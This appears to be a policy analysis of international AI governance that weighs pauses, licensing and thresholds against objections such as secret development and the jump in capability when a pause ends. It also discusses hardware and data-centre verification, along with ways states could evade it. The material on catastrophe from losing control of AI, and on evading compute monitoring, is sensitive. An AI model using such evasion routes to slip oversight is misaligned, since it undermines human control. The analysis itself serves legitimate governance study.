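The four cases that proved to be false alarms were all American: the swine flu campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

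The review shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. Some of the 88 warnings on those lists were right, including those about the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Industries also have a motive to call a justified warning a scare, as tobacco companies did.

But the review does not show that false alarms are rare. Its criteria put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an alarm was false, and evidence of safety is hard to produce. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from 4 to 36, or from 5 to 41 per cent of the total. The first criterion also excludes harmful reactions that no regulator ordered, such as parents refusing a vaccine. The review also omits the early restrictions on recombinant DNA, many of which arguably meet both criteria.

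Even judging all 88 cases correctly would not show how likely a new warning is to be false, because the cases are a sample of complaints about precaution, not of warnings. A proper estimate would need a list of warnings that researchers drew up before anyone knew the outcomes, including those that nobody now disputes and those that everyone has forgotten. Most of the 88 cases also concern chemicals, foods and medicines, so even that estimate might have little relevance to AI.

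### What the successful agreements shared

The successes are also a selective sample, because attempts that failed to produce a treaty are less famous. These successes can suggest what makes early agreement possible, but not how often attempts to reach it succeed.

| Feature | Earlier cases | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow target | Eight chemicals at first; lasers designed to blind | Possible for single uses, such as making biological weapons, but not for superintelligence |
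| Little to give up | Substitutes for CFCs; other weapons | Mostly absent, since governments and companies expect enormous benefits |
| An understood mechanism | Chlorine chemistry; eye injuries | Partial, with experiments but no theory that predicts loss of control |
| Rules that can change | Ozone limits tightened; DNA rules loosened | Possible, if states write it into an agreement |
| Few producers | A handful of large CFC manufacturers | Present for now among frontier developers |
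| Support from the United States | From the start on ozone and weather weapons; late on lasers | Absent for global governance |

The most important difference between these precedents and advanced AI is what states have to give up. Neither superpower expected weather weapons to decide the Cold War, but Trump has told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The precedents therefore support narrow bans and adjustable limits more than they support an open-ended halt. Crootof points out that states may regulate a technology they will not prohibit, as they did with nuclear weapons.

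International action on ozone is the most encouraging precedent for AI, since governments moved from an agreement on research to binding limits in 30 months. Those limits were simple to state because regulators could count tonnes of CFCs and chemists knew what each tonne would do. For AI, the nearest equivalent to tonnes of CFCs is computing power, but better algorithms would keep weakening any limit on it.

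The history of blinding lasers suggests that American policy can change quickly. The United States went from sole opponent to supporter in eight months, after products close to sale had shown that the danger was real. The AI break-ins of 2026 similarly made an abstract danger concrete, but the Trump administration was still rejecting international control that September. Accepting such control would mean giving up much more than the rifle attachment at stake in the laser case.

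## Whether early international action would do more harm than good

Someone can accept that people might lose control of AI and still oppose early international action, because a measure meant to reduce a real danger can make that danger worse. In the break-even calculation, such a measure has negative effectiveness. Claims that a measure will backfire are also forecasts, so they need evidence just as claims about the danger do.

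### Development that moves abroad or into secret

If only some countries restrict AI, developers and investors may move elsewhere. A government may also sign an agreement and break it in secret. In both cases, careful states lose influence over the technology to less careful ones. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and secretly built a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

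How much a country loses by stopping alone depends on how fast its rivals catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between two countries and assumes that a six-month lead would last about 12 months after the leader stopped. The reasoning is that a follower who learns mostly from the leader has less left to learn as the gap closes.

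In Gan's model, restraint by one country can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on its form. The chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent. But if the leader slows down whenever its own monthly risk reaches a set limit, the chance rises to 97 per cent, because the leader slows most when AI is already very capable, and the rival's unregulated programme can then catch up. The inputs are illustrative, and the results assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes its programme, so they are better evidence of how a rule could increase the risk than of how large the increase would be.

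If both countries pause, each still has to catch the other's cheating in time to respond. Gan assumes that they keep acquiring computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months. A secret programme would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it began on the first day of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later. Inspectors would therefore have to find cheating faster as the pause went on, and monitoring would cost more. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

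States might be less tempted to cheat than this suggests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which pausing becomes a state's best response to its rival once the state thinks catastrophe is likely enough and fears it more than losing. Trump's speeches suggest that his government does not meet these conditions.

This objection is strongest against moratoriums and prohibitions, and it also applies to strict licensing. It is weaker against incident-reporting requirements, because a company has little reason to move abroad to avoid filing reports.

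### Rules built around today's technology

Officials may set a numerical threshold to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones, and that threshold may become outdated as the technology changes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute describes rules that governments make before they understand the problem as "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase it borrows from a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

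The EU's AI Act shows how a regulatory threshold can go out of date. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that this threshold is fixed, while the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the largest training runs grow 16-fold in two years, and a threshold that once covered only exceptional models comes to cover many ordinary ones. Officials can change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for updating it automatically.

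It is not obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects thresholds to rise so that they continue to cover only a few of the most advanced systems. MIRI's limits are tied to a fixed level of danger, so they would have to fall as algorithms improve. A treaty should specify which purpose its threshold serves, or its members will disagree at every review.

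Incident reporting is the least vulnerable to this problem, because a report can describe a kind of accident that nobody foresaw.

### Who gains from the rules

The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that regulation often keeps new competitors out, as occupational licences do in some professions. If complying with an AI licensing system cost $20 million a year, a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI would lose 0.2 per cent of its budget, while a start-up that spends $100 million would lose 20 per cent. Large companies can also afford more staff to help write the standards.

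Belfield answers that frontier training is so expensive that governments need to regulate only five to ten of the biggest companies, for which compliance would be a small part of the cost. This is a good answer for rules that apply only at the frontier, but not for MIRI's limits, which a university or start-up could reach with about $500,000 of chips. A government that mainly fears losing control of AI might still accept less competition, since fewer developers would be easier to inspect.

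Early action could also concentrate power in a few states. Belfield would allow a country to import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation, and suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly. That would give other countries a reason to join, but also leave them dependent on the suppliers. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) says that some countries already seek strategic advantage through export controls, which makes others less willing to cooperate. Many of its contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes that want access to chips, but negotiators have to take the complaint seriously if an agreement needs China.

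Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the current race creates more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could move the world toward totalitarianism, and that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight. Limiting inspections to chips and data centres would reduce the risk of totalitarianism, but bans on research would still require governments to watch people.

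### A jump when a pause ends

Chips and algorithms can improve during a pause on training more capable models, so developers can use several years' improvements at once when the pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows mathematically that an early pause delays the end point by less than its length, because computing power continues to grow.

In Gan's example, it takes 18 months without a pause to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It takes about 11 months after a one-year pause and about six and a half after a two-year pause. The two-year pause would therefore delay that final stage by only about a year, and people would have much less time to notice problems once development resumed. Bostrom adds that the world would have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

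A faster restart can still be safer if researchers make progress on safety during the pause. In the same example, a joint 12-month pause with continued safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, despite the jump. If safety research achieved little, most of that benefit would disappear.

States could reduce the jump in AI capabilities after a pause by limiting chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this is feasible because so few companies make the necessary parts: only three produce the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. States could also let developers restart in small steps. Neither measure would stop people from improving algorithms.

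### Warnings that seem to prove false

If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, people may decide that the warnings were wrong and ignore later ones. Bostrom points out that the same could happen if governments ignore the call for a pause and nothing goes wrong. Some of the loss of credibility therefore comes from giving the warning, whether or not anyone acts on it.

There is little evidence of how much credibility governments would lose if they acted against a danger from AI that never appeared. They could reduce the loss by announcing how likely they think the danger is. If they act on a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, there is a 90 per cent chance that none would have happened even without action, so a decade without one would not show that they were wrong. But voters may not remember the percentage, especially if the measure cost them a lot. A moratorium risks more credibility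 than a testing agreement, and an early moratorium may use up public support that states will need later.

### What a delay would cost

Bostrom's paper contains the best-known attempt to weigh the benefits of superintelligence against its risks. It considers only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have on average 40 years left. If it goes well, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it when

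(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is less relevant to a treaty than it looks, because it comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and most proposals are for a delay. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk. The table shows some of his results.

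| Assumptions | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 1% of its level each year | None | None |
| Risk falls by 10% a year | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Risk falls by 50% a year | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Risk falls by 10% a year, and people discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after superintelligence is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |

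Whether a long delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the speed of safety progress, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. In the second row, the delays in both columns end when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. At that point, waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but the chance of dying before the launch would cancel out the gain.

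Another important assumption is the death rate during the wait. The model converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are not close to death. With the lower rate, the optimal wait under the same formula lasts until the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, the wait is roughly a decade instead of eight months.

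The result also depends on whose lives count. Suppose people value the rest of humanity's future as much as another 10,000 years of life for each person alive now, and expect humanity to have that future without superintelligence. The limit then falls from 97 per cent to about 12 per cent. If they value it at 100,000 years, the limit is about 1 per cent.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and much of what living people actually want. He thinks few people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and he would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance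 of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse this view of ethics as a whole, but thinks its implications are worth working out. He also states in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Despite these weaknesses, the paper makes a fair point against indefinite bans. People die while they wait for superintelligence, so a delay has to reduce the risk of extinction enough to justify those deaths. A one-year delay would need to reduce it only slightly. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, the delay would be worthwhile for people alive today if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

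Bostrom prefers to move quickly until developers can build human-level AI, then pause briefly before deploying it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing about it, so each month of the pause would achieve more. Miotti's argument favors earlier action, because monitoring may become impossible once developing superintelligence takes few resources. States could respond to both arguments by starting now to build the means to verify a pause, the kind of option that Sunstein recommends.

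### Expiry dates, reviews and exemptions

Diplomats have used most of the proposed safeguards in other treaties, but nobody has tried them in a binding agreement on frontier AI.

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a fixed date unless states renew it, so whoever wants to keep the restriction has to make the case again. It also makes a short pause easier to keep. In Gan's main example, a secret programme would need 12 months from the start of a pause to catch up with the leader, so it could not overtake the leader during a shorter pause, even if nobody detected it. Between countries with equal computing power, a rival six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up. States can still extend a rule indefinitely, as members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995 after its initial 25-year term. A rule could also expire while the danger remains, after developers have spent the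 pause buying chips.

Scheduled reviews worked well for the ozone treaty. For AI, they would have to be more frequent, and states would need to be able to raise or lower a threshold.

States can also agree that a treaty will take effect only once certain countries have joined. This protects early members from restraining themselves while rivals continue, but gives the missing countries a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force. The Montreal Protocol required only 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and took effect in 16 months. A similar rule based on computing power would give the United States a veto if the required share were above 25 per cent, because it has 75 per cent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers.

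Exemptions for existing uses, which MIRI's draft includes, preserve the benefits people already enjoy but do not provide those that depend on more capable models. The exemptions would also require inspectors to check that companies were not secretly training new models on the chips they used to serve customers.

### Verification through chips and data centres

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special hardware in data centres and a shared facility that both sides trust to check computations without revealing secrets. The report considers verification less likely to work for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, partly because governments would resist inspection.

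Ansari assessed 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing some methods by using them to enforce export controls first. That could provide useful experience, but China might distrust tools that the United States had developed to deny it chips. Amodo, which has a commercial interest in the field, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system to rerun AI computations and check that they match what the operator declared.

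| Method | How far it has got | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | In use | Misses chips outside the cloud | Ansari |
| Satellite searches for data centres | In use | May miss sites below 10 megawatts | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Recognising AI training from power and network use | 95 per cent accurate in cooperative tests | No systematic tests against deliberate evasion | Ansari |
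| Rerunning declared computations | Pilot under construction | Does not find undeclared chips | Amodo |
| Locating a chip by how quickly it answers trusted servers | Proposed, using existing technology | Not yet in use for export controls | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
| Counting computation inside the chip | Needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years to spread | No working prototype | Ansari |

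Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. They expect that inspectors could control declared facilities and track new chips, but finding chips that are already hidden is harder. The research group Epoch AI has located the facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably find more.

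Satellites can reliably detect a site with about 10,000 H100 chips but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's draft would put any group of more than 16 H100s under inspection. Running at full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's upper limit for a training run, in just over a day. Satellites therefore could not enforce the draft without help from sales records, informants and inspections on the ground. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that one way of checking for banned algorithms works only on monitored chips, so it cannot rule out research in small secret data centres.

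A detection system is useful only if someone is willing to act on what it finds. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, notes that states have historically not demanded special inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. It proposes that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. Nobody has tested whether the United States or China would admit the inspectors.

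The most useful tests of these methods are attempts to defeat them. Amodo reports that the start-up Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team try to defeat verification tools on racks of H100s, and that the team publishes its failures as well as its successes. States could pay for much more of this work before agreeing to any limit on AI. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not remain concentrated for much longer than it takes to develop the most important methods, so postponing the research could make a later agreement impossible to verify.

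### Which objections apply to which measures

The objections grow stronger as measures become stricter, but each measure has its own weak points.

| Measure | Objections that apply most | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reporting | Paperwork weighs more on small companies | Simpler duties for small developers |
| Common testing | Tests go out of date; large companies may shape them | Scheduled reviews and independent testers |
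| Capability thresholds | Definitions go out of date; crossing one without harm may discredit later warnings | An independent body that can propose changes in either direction |
| Licensing | Favours large companies; development may move abroad; gives the licensing states power over others | High thresholds, common standards and a wider group of states in charge |
| Moratorium | Secret development; a jump at the end; lost credibility; delayed benefits | A short fixed term, inspections ready beforehand, limits on new chips and continued safety research |
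| Prohibition | All of the above except a jump, which applies only if the ban ends; benefits may never arrive | Exemptions for existing uses, entry into force only with the United States and China, regular votes on renewal and much better verification |
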